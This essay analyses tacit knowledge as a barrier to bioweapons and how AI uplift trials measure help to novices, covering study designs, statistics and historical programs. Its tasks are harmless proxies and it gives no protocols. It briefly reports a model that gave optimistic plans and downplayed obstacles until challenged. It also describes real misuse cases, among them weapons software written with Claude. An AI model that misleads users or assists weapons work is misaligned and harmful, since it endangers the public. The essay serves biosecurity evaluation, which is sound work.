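Ben Ouagrham-Gormley strongly emphasizes skill that a team holds collectively. She argues that it tends to disappear when the team breaks up, because each member leaves with only part of it. If the work really needs a team, this would make it especially difficult for a lone attacker.

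The Stepnogorsk case does not show which kind of knowledge the visitors brought. They may have demonstrated movements that nobody could put into words, which a text-based AI system could not have taught. Or they may have mostly answered questions that the protocols had left open, in which case a fuller document or a text-based AI system might have provided some of the same help.

Knowledge can be hard to write down without being hard to acquire, though the two are easy to confuse. The standard example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. Nobody can learn it from a book, but most children learn quickly once they have a bicycle, so needing this skill would hold back very few people.

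Policy documents have stretched the term "tacit knowledge" in other ways, or left it out. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) searched influential reports on synthetic biology and biosecurity and found that several never used it. A background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention did discuss tacit knowledge, but as something that web technologies and kits were making easier to transfer. Marris and colleagues argue that this loses the original meaning, which is know-how that people gain by working and learning with others. They suspect that institutions ignore the idea because it undermines their claims about how revolutionary, or how dangerous, the new biology is. They may be right, but scholars who study tacit knowledge also have a professional stake in its importance.

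### The case against the barrier

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that AI safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may therefore be falsely reassuring. Their main historical example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no formal scientific training but taught himself enough chemistry from the internet to build the bomb he used in 2011.

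Brent and McKelvey treat knowledge as tacit only while people can't easily put it into words, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay about their paper. They want to break the supposed barrier into separate capabilities, such as choosing between alternatives or solving an unexpected problem, and ask whether an AI model can explain each one. They held dialogues with three models from 2024 and judged the models' guidance accurate on a laboratory task relevant to dangerous viruses.

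Breivik is a counterexample to the claim that an untrained person always needs a teacher. But his notes, as the essay describes them, show that he needed more than written instructions. He had to adapt to practical constraints and repeatedly work out what had gone wrong. He seems to have needed tacit knowledge and acquired it by practice. The dialogues have a similar limit, since they show what a model can put into words but don't test whether a novice could use it.

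Jia and colleagues make a narrower and more testable criticism. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier and that it often takes years and good mentors to develop. But they argue that people combine it with basic laboratory skills, which novices can learn in weeks or months, into a single barrier that looks larger than either. As evidence that ordinary people learn the basics, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter the synthetic biology competition iGEM each year.

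The article is right that basic laboratory skill is common. But degree students have teachers, equipment and classmates, and the figure leaves out people who tried to learn and gave up. The numbers also don't support the article's most important premise, that the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic skills. If even one step requires expert judgment, millions of people with basic skills could all get stuck there.

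### Skill, management or feedback?

The historical cases do not separate missing skill from other problems very well.

| Case | Missing skill? | Poor management? | Missing feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's biological program | Probably. Its head had studied viruses, not bacteria | Yes. Leaders exaggerated progress to please Asahara | Yes. The cult released material it had not shown to be harmful |
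| Al-Qaeda's biological effort | Probably. A former medical technician did the work | Unclear | Unclear |
| Iraq's biological program | Yes. Loyal staff replaced capable scientists | Yes, for the same reason | Probably. Staff feared punishment for failure |
| Soviet transfer to Stepnogorsk | Yes, until the visitors came | Probably. Secrecy limited contact between sites | Apparently not. The staff knew they had not succeeded |
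| Livermore exercise | Yes, but expert staff filled some of the gap | Some. The early work lacked continuity | Yes. The team had no test and few people to talk to |

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that management affects whether people gain skill, so poor management and missing skill aren't really rival explanations. Poor management can also destroy feedback. According to her book, Iraqi staff, like some in the Soviet program, reported false results because failure brought harsh penalties. In a roundtable on the book, Eden and colleagues mention a similar problem in the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programs, where frightened scientists gave their dictators unrealistic reports of progress.

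Both sides of the debate give feedback too little attention. A child learns to ride a bicycle quickly partly because every mistake is immediately obvious. Someone who practises for years without learning which attempts failed may improve very little. An investigator who later finds that person unskilled might blame a lack of tacit knowledge, when missing feedback was part of the cause.

Some claims about tacit knowledge in these cases also go beyond the evidence. Philip Egert wrote in the roundtable that Aum failed after moving from Tokyo to Mount Fuji because it lost tacit knowledge. The cult may have lost some useful routines in the move, but it had probably never made a harmful agent before it, so it is hard to see how the move could explain the failure.

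### From chemistry to biology

Brent and McKelvey assert that Breivik's chemistry was clearly more complex than the laboratory work involved in handling animal viruses. If so, his success might suggest that a determined novice could also do the biology. The inference is weak even if they are right about complexity, because a novice's success depends less on the number of steps than on how often a step goes wrong for reasons the instructions don't mention, and whether the novice notices.

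Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that skill does not transfer well even between two organisms, so she would expect little to transfer from chemistry to biology. Danzig also distinguished between the two fields when he explained Aum's record. The Al-Abud network's chemists failed at chemistry, so Breivik's success is not typical even of that field.

Some of Breivik's strengths, such as persistence and the ability to learn from the internet, could carry over to other fields. Researchers could test this by recruiting people who have taught themselves a demanding skill in one field, giving them a harmless but unfamiliar task in another, and seeing whether they do better than people without such a record. One famous success can't answer the question, because it leaves out everyone who was equally determined and failed.

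### What would count against each view?

In 2016, Lynn Eden asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would survive new tools for editing genes, and how anyone would know. Another failed program would not settle the question, because supporters of the argument could call it more evidence of missing tacit knowledge, and critics could blame poor leadership or bad luck. Either side can also protect its position by how it defines tacit knowledge. If a novice learns a skill quickly, a supporter can say the skill wasn't the important kind of tacit knowledge. A critic can define tacit knowledge as whatever people can't explain, and then say it is gone as soon as someone explains it.

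Observations of harmless work could be more decisive:

- **MacKenzie and Spinardi** would have a problem if engineers who had only documents quickly reproduced an equally intricate civilian device after everyone with experience of it had gone.
- **Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's** view would look much weaker if people working alone, with documents or AI but no mentor, regularly completed unfamiliar biology projects with several stages.
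- **Brent and McKelvey** would have to reconsider if novices with complete, accurate written guidance failed about as often as novices with ordinary documents.
- **Jia and colleagues** would be wrong about the basics if most novices still couldn't perform them after several months. If novices mastered the basics but still failed at whole projects, the basics would be a poor guide to the risk.

These results could also differ between tasks, so researchers would need to choose the tasks before they saw who succeeded.

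### Splitting the term into skills

"Tacit knowledge" is too broad to measure as one thing, so an evaluator has to split it into observable skills. The spectrum Jia and colleagues propose is a useful start, though its learning times are estimates from their laboratory experience, not trial results.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn | What an observer could record on a harmless task |
|---|---|---|
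| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Whether repeated attempts give consistent results |
| Carrying out a procedure | Weeks to months | Whether the person completes the steps in order and on time |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Whether the person notices a known fault before continuing |
| Adapting a procedure | Months to years | Whether it still works with different equipment |
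| Diagnosing new failures | Years | Whether the person finds the cause of a fault that the manual leaves out |

If these estimates are roughly right, a trial of a few weeks gives novices time to learn the first skill and perhaps parts of the next two. It can't show how they would do after years of practice.

Different kinds of tacit knowledge should respond to different kinds of help, so evaluators can also separate them by varying the help. Suppose that 30 of 100 novices straighten a bicycle wheel with an ordinary manual. An experienced mechanic then adds everything she can put into words to the manual, and 45 of another 100 succeed. A third group of 100 gets the ordinary manual and a week of practice on spare wheels, and 65 succeed. The expanded manual raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, and the week of practice raises it by 35. An evaluator who saw only the first group might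 blame tacit knowledge for all 70 failures.

A text-based AI system might provide much of what the mechanic added to the manual. To test whether it could also shorten the practice, researchers could give a fourth group both the practice wheels and the AI. Comparing these groups would not measure communal knowledge, because everyone works alone. To measure that, researchers would need to compare established teams with newly formed ones.

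Evaluators should also record whose skill a participant is using. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that such a laboratory reduces the skill its users need, but people still built and stocked AutoDNA, fixed some of its breakdowns and interpreted some of its results. The published demonstrations did not measure how much AutoDNA would help a novice. The Livermore physicists had a similar advantage when they sent written requests to expert staff. A novice who succeeds in an AI-run laboratory may have learned no laboratory skills and might be unable to repeat the work without it.

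## What have trials of AI help measured so far?

Few studies have compared beginners working with and without AI in a real laboratory. The largest found no significant benefit on its main measure. Studies in which people answer questions or write plans on a computer have found large benefits. AI models could often do the computer tasks on their own, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

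Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. Half studied a biological subject, but nobody had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Participants came in four hours a day, five days a week, and worked alone. They earned hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

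The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

Both groups attempted the same five harmless proxy tasks, modelled on the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The instructions gave the goal but no procedure, so participants had to find one themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

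The trial avoided several of Livermore's weaknesses. The researchers registered the main outcome before the work began, and the scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the study ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task because the supplies they had provided made the original mark too hard to reach. They did not yet know which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

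| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production, using a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The strongest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, or keeping cells alive and growing, but the difference just missed significance (P = 0.059). It became significant, at 80% against 63%, when the researchers counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session. This comparison is less reliable because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them, four independent tests would still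 produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

Still, AI users succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts, so AI plausibly helped with this task. The internet-only group's result is also relevant to the dispute over tacit knowledge, because more than half of these beginners learned, without a teacher, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor.

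Active Site explains the low rate for the full sequence by saying that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the internet-only rates in the table gives 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12, or about 1.2%, which is about one of the 76 people in that group. Five people completed all three. One reason for the difference is that participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so the virus production rate already takes cell culture into account. But leaving out the cell culture rate raises the product to only about 2%, so the people who succeeded at one hard task were evidently more likely to succeed at another.

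An average over all beginners may therefore be a poor guide to the most capable ones, who are more worrying. Only nine people in the trial finished the core sequence, too few to show whether AI helps capable beginners more or less than others. One small clue comes from a test of nonverbal reasoning. In the internet-only group, people who scored higher on the test did better at cell culture. The estimated advantage was nearly the same among AI users, so there is no sign that AI made up for lower ability.

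### How many people does a trial need?

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, which required about 75 people per group if, as they assumed from pilot work, 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that outside forecasters were also too optimistic, with median forecasts of 12% and 27%.

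Because so few people finished, the trial had much less statistical power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

A standard approximation shows how large a trial would have to be to detect a doubling of the success rate. If p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is

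n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many as the actual trial had. This assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, which correspond to the 1.96 and 0.84 in the calculation (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.00436.

The answer depends heavily on the starting rate and the size of the effect:

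| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 6.6% | 9.24% (1.4 times as high) | 1,600 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (twice as high) | 320 |
| 6.6% | 21.6% (15 points higher) | 80 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |

The trial used a one-sided test, for which about 250 people per group would be enough to detect the doubling. Such a test can show that AI helped but not that it made people do worse, which is a real possibility when models give wrong advice.

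The trial's null result is thus fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not raise beginners' completion rate by 15 or 20 percentage points, but poor evidence that they did not double it. A company that relies on a finding of "no significant uplift" to decide whether its model needs stronger safeguards could miss an effect it would care about.

### Getting further without finishing

Because so few people finished, the researchers also looked at how far everyone got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one, the last step of molecular cloning, which means assembling pieces of DNA. In its plain-language summary, Active Site reports 16 of 17 steps.

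The count of 21 out of 22 overstates the evidence that AI helped, because the steps are not separate tests. In a bicycle race with 22 checkpoints, a team that starts well will probably have more riders through most of the later checkpoints too, even if it gains nothing after the first mile. Hong and colleagues therefore also modelled the furthest step each person reached. Depending on the task, they put the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, which is decent evidence of a benefit. AI users were also ahead on the partial-success milestones that the researchers had registered in advance, for every task except virus production.

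The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of falling in that range if the model's assumptions are right. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all.

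For the core sequence, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, even though the AI group had done slightly worse (a ratio of 0.79). The model treats AI's effects on different tasks as related, so the better results on cell culture and other tasks raised the estimate for the sequence. That is a reasonable way to use scarce data, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial. An AI system might also help with easy tasks but not with the hard one that stops most people, and nine completions are too few for the model to rule this out.

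Whether partial progress matters depends on what happens next. Someone who gets stuck at a later step may need only another month, in which case AI has brought them closer to success, or they may be stuck at a step that AI can't help with. Reaching a late stage doesn't always mean being close, since Aum's members got as far as carrying out an attack, apparently without ever having a harmful agent.

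Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. This may be because beginners needed to see how someone handles cells, or because the models weren't good enough.

People who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, but AI may still have helped them. The researchers randomly assigned access to AI, not how much people used it, so people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. Four in ten AI users never uploaded a picture for the models to examine, so some of them probably got less help than the models could have given.

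### What makes a good task?

The Los Alamos pilot was much smaller. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work. Five could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the other five could use only the internet. Everyone had two attempts at the three-day task.

Three of the five AI users finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five others. Within two attempts, four AI users and three of the others had finished. But a final laboratory test confirmed the intended product for only three people in the AI group and two in the other, so one person in each group had finished without making it. Counting only completed steps would not have revealed this.

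The results are consistent with uplift, as the researchers say, but equally consistent with no uplift. Suppose seven of the ten people would have finished with or without AI. A random split would put at least four of those seven in the AI group half the time. The 3-to-1 result on the first attempt is more impressive, but a result at least that favourable to AI would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, including some in the internet-only group, so the study did not compare AI with the internet alone.

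The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. They first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, but it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Participants found the interface distracting and mostly used text instead. The o1 model seemed to fix the button problem, but some people said its long answers slowed them down.

From this experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues drew up five criteria for a good task, in order of importance:

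1. It is safe, even when beginners make mistakes.
2. It is "resolving", meaning that very few people can complete it without AI.
3. It is representative of what the actor in the threat model would have to do.
4. It has separate segments, so that someone who fails one can still try the next.
5. It has objective outcomes, such as a measurement rather than an observer's opinion that the result looks good.

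Their own task failed the second test, because most people in the internet-only group finished it. They suggest making such tasks harder by limiting the time, leaving out some supplies or mislabelling samples.

Testing a task in segments is especially useful for finding a bottleneck. If a novice fails at one step, researchers can supply the finished product of that step and test the novice on the next. Otherwise, they would learn about the later step only from people who were good at the earlier one. Hong and colleagues did this to some extent. Participants could try virus production without succeeding at cloning, but they had to succeed at cell culture first.

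The second criterion depends on how large a gain evaluators expect. A task that almost nobody can complete is ideal for detecting a large jump in the success rate. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 1% to 21% takes only about 35 people per group, while the same 20-point rise from 20% to 40% takes about 80. But detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes thousands of people. A very hard task therefore suits evaluators who expect AI to turn novices into competent technicians, while those who expect a modest relative gain need an easier task or a much larger trial.

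Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people and laboratories vary too much for significance tests to make sense in uplift studies, and that researchers should instead record in detail how people use AI and where they go wrong. They are right that descriptions can reveal a problem like the imaginary red button, which no success rate would explain. But a regulator can't determine from ten careful descriptions whether AI caused the one extra person to finish. That requires numbers, and large trials can collect both numbers and descriptions.

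### Why are the gains larger on a computer?

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, none of which required laboratory work. Some participants spent up to 13 hours on a problem. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. They also beat experts who used only the internet on three of the four sets for which the researchers had those experts' results.

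In the headline result, novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly 3.4-fold, although the headline describes the odds ratio as novices being 4.16 times as accurate. The gain is large, but most answers were wrong even with AI.

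Mistaking odds for probabilities can mislead readers much more when success is common than when it is rare. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recreating a virus. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. Transformer's news story *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". That would be nearly right if only 2% of people had succeeded without AI, because the rate with AI would then be about 9%. If 20% had succeeded without AI, the rate with AI would be 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

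The computer studies found gains that the laboratory trial did not, although all of them compared AI with the internet alone. One explanation is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill, which answering questions does not. A simpler difference is that AI models can answer the questions themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On one set of questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%, so a person who copied that model's answers would have done better than the average participant. For tasks like these, an uplift study largely measures how much of the model's ability shows up in the user's results.

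In the laboratory, a person has to turn the model's advice into physical work, so a score for the advice at best measures one input to the result.

The exception among the eight problem sets, a long virology problem, supports this reading. Both groups received the published paper containing the key method, and the group without AI scored slightly higher (58% against 53%). The researchers suspect that handing out the paper removed much of what AI would have contributed. If they are right, the measured uplift depended on how hard the source was to find. Livermore had no comparison group, but one would have faced the same issue with the laboratory's literature searches. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the virology problem, so the result deserves less weight.

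Participants in both groups were overconfident. When novices said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. A confident wrong answer loses a few points on a computer-based test, but in a laboratory someone may spend weeks acting on it.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Something similar happened in the eight-week trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published a reanalysis of the molecular cloning task. They used AI conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out where participants had failed.

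The task had a planning part, in which participants chose materials and a method, and a hands-on part. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. According to the original analysis, 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so it looked as if the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the hands-on part.

But many of the 56 had requested several materials, some right and some wrong. The notebooks showed which ones they had used in their last attempt.

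| AI users who... | Original count | After checking the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a workable method | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on step | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The reanalysis suggests that planning was a bigger obstacle than hands-on work. Of the 48 people who requested materials but failed, the original count had 4 failing at planning and 44 at hands-on work. The corrected count has 31 failing at planning and at most 17 at hands-on work. The models often gave wrong advice about planning, and the original analysis had counted many of the resulting errors as a lack of manual skill.

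Rodriguez and colleagues say the hands-on success rate could be "as high as" 41%. The hedge is necessary because the 29 people with a workable plan may have been more capable than the rest, and some of the others might have failed at the bench even with a perfect plan. The counts don't show that AI caused every wrong choice, since a participant could misread good advice or ignore it. They also cover only the AI group. In the internet-only group, 18% succeeded at cloning, but we would need to check their notebooks in the same way to know whether they planned better or had better lab skills.

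By a rough calculation, better advice might have doubled the number of successes. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The success rate for the whole AI group would have been 32%, well above the internet-only group's 18%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that people with bad plans were as capable as those with good ones, and it covers only one of the three tasks. But it shows that the trial's result for cloning depended a great deal on the quality of the models in mid-2025.

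Those models are now out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift, which is likely for the planning part. It is less clear whether newer models would also help more people complete the full sequence, because virus production was about as hard as cloning and the reanalysis did not examine virus production.

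### Trials are slower than models

In an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's leaders proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, because a developer usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Developers would keep using quick tests for each new model, and the trials would show how much those tests can be trusted.

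This arrangement works only if a developer can still act on a bad result. A company that runs its model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards six months later, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), nobody can take back the copies. The essay makes exceptions for published weights and for cases where even a few months of extra risk would be too much.

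According to METR, trials like this are limited by a shortage of people who can organise them. This one took a team of four more than a year. Money is apparently a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known sets of biology test questions. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 320 people per group would cost about $8 million, but the real figure would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed. Finding space and supervision for 640 beginners might be harder than finding the money.

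The essay also warns that a trial measures the model and its user together. If people are still learning to use AI, or if others later build better tools around the same model, a trial will understate how much the model can eventually help. Because of this, and because safeguards take months to build, the essay advises companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed. Studying teams of experts would be even harder, because researchers would have to recruit the experts and decide what counts as success on a problem nobody has solved.

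As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the eight-week trial with newer models. Recent tests have mostly examined AI without human users. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's model carried out a simulated laboratory workflow on its own. Such tests can show whether a model's advice has improved, which the reanalysis suggests is important, but not what a beginner would do with that advice.

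AISI has done laboratory studies with people and said in its 2025 report that it aimed to publish more of the results. AISI found that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks," according to Transformer. This alone doesn't establish uplift, because five of the 76 people without AI in Hong and colleagues' trial also completed all three core tasks.

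## Which bottlenecks should an uplift evaluation measure?

Five kinds of bottleneck appear in the old programs and the recent trials: information, practical skill, judging whether one's own work has succeeded, organisation and persistence, and access to materials. AI companies have far more evidence about information than about the other four. An evaluation that measures only information can be badly wrong about uplift, because perfect help at an easy stage changes little if most people get stuck at another.

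### Five kinds of bottleneck

| Bottleneck | Example from the old programs | Studies that observe it | Studies that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Livermore's physicists had to work out what to ask | Question tests and plan-writing trials | Trials that hand out the key source |
| Practical skill | Stepnogorsk's staff had the protocols but could not make the product | Wet-lab trials | Question tests and plan-writing trials |
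| Judging one's own work | Aum released material it had not shown to be harmful | Studies that compare people's confidence with their results | Studies that record only who finished |
| Organisation and persistence | Iraq replaced capable scientists with loyal ones | Case histories and companies' monitoring of real users | Trials of people working alone for hours or weeks |
| Access to materials | Livermore assumed that the team had every material | Case histories and, in part, monitoring | Trials in a stocked laboratory |

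Question tests are quick and inexpensive, but a model can score well on them even if its users learn little from it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, compares the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Both models scored higher than the median expert on 200 molecular biology questions. But when 20 people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using only one of the two models, 17 scored zero.

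Some of these people may not have known what to ask. Refusals may also explain some of the zeros, since Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology prompts in a separate test. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it can't show that neither model offers novices material uplift, as Reflection concluded. The trial was also tiny. One of the ten people with Kimi K3 got a high score, 56, so the true rate of high scores could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

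Wet-lab trials test practical skill more directly. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory procedures, some with the company's model Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people think. It could equally mean that the procedures were easy.

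The ability to judge one's own work would be the easiest bottleneck to add to existing trials, because assessors could ask participants whether a sample worked before testing it. Suppose that 100 novices repair a bicycle's brakes, 40 succeed and 60 say they have succeeded. At least 20 people then wrongly think their brakes are fixed, which the 40% success rate would not reveal.

AI could make this problem worse. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a published report on the model's abilities and safeguards, Anthropic reported that the model gave optimistic plans and played down obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. A specialist might therefore benefit from the same answer that leads a novice to waste a month.

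Trials rarely measure organisation and persistence, because participants usually work alone and stop on a fixed date. AI companies can see more of both by monitoring their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group ran several copies of Claude like a small engineering team, with separate copies writing code, reviewing it and doing research. When a test firing apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

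In another of the company's cases, someone preparing a weapons proposal had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer and revised the draft after each critique. Livermore's designers missed having this kind of criticism, because the rules kept them from talking with colleagues. The company's cases involved conventional weapons, and nobody knows how the users would have done without AI. But the cases suggest that AI can partly stand in for colleagues, an effect researchers would probably not see in a trial of individuals working on a set task. Researchers could compare teams with and without AI, and record who keeps going after a failure.

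Access to materials is the hardest bottleneck to study, since a realistic test would require people to try to buy things they should not have. In plan-writing trials, participants only describe how they would get supplies. As a proxy, researchers could give people a budget to equip an ordinary hobby project. This would show whether AI makes routine purchasing easier, but not whether it helps anyone get past controls on dangerous materials. Anthropic found that individual requests about purchasing tend to look mundane, which limits monitoring as well.

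### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a project has four stages, with success rates of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%. The value of AI help depends on where it comes:

| Change | Chance of completing the project | Compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 2% | 1 |
| First stage made certain | 2.5% | 1.25 times |
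| One middle stage made certain | 4% | 2 times |
| Last stage doubled, from 10% to 20% | 4% | 2 times |
| Last stage made certain | 20% | 10 times |
| Every stage raised by a fifth | 4.1% | 2.1 times |

Making a stage certain to succeed multiplies the overall success rate by 1/p, where p is that stage's original success rate. With a first-stage success rate of 80%, perfect help at that stage would multiply the overall rate by only 1.25. Raising the last stage's success rate from 10% to 12.5% would have the same effect.

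This arithmetic is a good reason to measure stages separately, but it can mislead anyone who takes it as a forecast.

One problem is that the same ability, training or management can affect several stages. Suppose that the people who get through one of the 50% stages are exactly the people who get through the other. Together the two stages then stop half of the people instead of three-quarters, so the total is 4% instead of 2%. Making one of these stages certain would not raise the total, because everyone it helped would still fail the other, whereas it would double the total if the stages were independent. Some overlap is plausible, since people who succeeded at one hard task in Hong and colleagues' trial were more likely to succeed at another.

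Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives the correct overall success rate if each rate is measured only among people who passed all the earlier stages. But even these rates can't reliably predict the effect of help, because help at one stage lets less capable people reach the next.

People also retry. If the last stage has a 10% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. But people retry only when they notice that they have failed. If they notice half of their failures and otherwise carry on with a bad result, the chance drops to 18%. An AI system that helped them notice every failure would raise the chance back to 65% without making any single attempt more likely to work, so a trial that gave everyone one attempt would show no uplift.

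Finally, AI may help a little at every stage. Raising the chance of success by one-fifth at each of the four stages roughly doubles the chance of finishing, but most of the individual gains would be hard to detect. A trial with 80% power needs about 380 people per group to detect a rise from 50% to 60%, and about 3,800 to detect a rise from 10% to 12%. A trial with 75 people per group would probably detect only the gain at the first stage, from 80% to 96%.

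Evaluators therefore need to measure the whole project as well as its stages. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework developed at Amazon in which experts estimate the chance of success for each stage of a written plan and, separately, for the entire plan. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The estimates are still opinions about a document, but the experts don't have to assume that the stages are independent.

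### Novices or trained people?

Most uplift trials recruit novices, partly because they are easy to split at random into comparable groups. A single rule, such as a limit of two weeks' laboratory experience, selects people who are similar enough for this. Experienced people differ much more, since a researcher three years out of a doctorate and a professor with 20 years in another specialty may both count as experts.

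A crossover trial avoids much of this problem by comparing people with themselves. Suppose experienced mechanics take one to eight hours to do a repair, and AI saves each one half an hour. A comparison of two groups of ten would probably miss the saving, because the result would depend mostly on which group got the faster mechanics. If each mechanic did two similar repairs, one with AI and one without, the saving would be much easier to see. Half should start with AI, in case people do better the second time. Even then, mechanics who start with AI could apply what they learned from it to the repair without AI, which would make the measured uplift too small.

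Gupta and colleagues used a weaker version of this design. One group wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so any improvement may have come partly from the extra day's work.

Critics of novice trials say that trained people matter more than novices. The head of Aum's biological program had postgraduate training, and federal investigators concluded that a specialist sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Trained people also know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit from a better model long before novices do. Evaluators who test only novices may therefore detect the risk too late.

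The main counterargument is that novices far outnumber specialists. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass harm. A country of 300 million would then have 300 such people, but its 200,000 biology PhDs would include an average of only 0.2. If AI raised the novices' chance of success by 1 in 10,000, it would add 0.03 expected successes, compared with 0.02 if it raised the specialists' chance by 10 percentage points.

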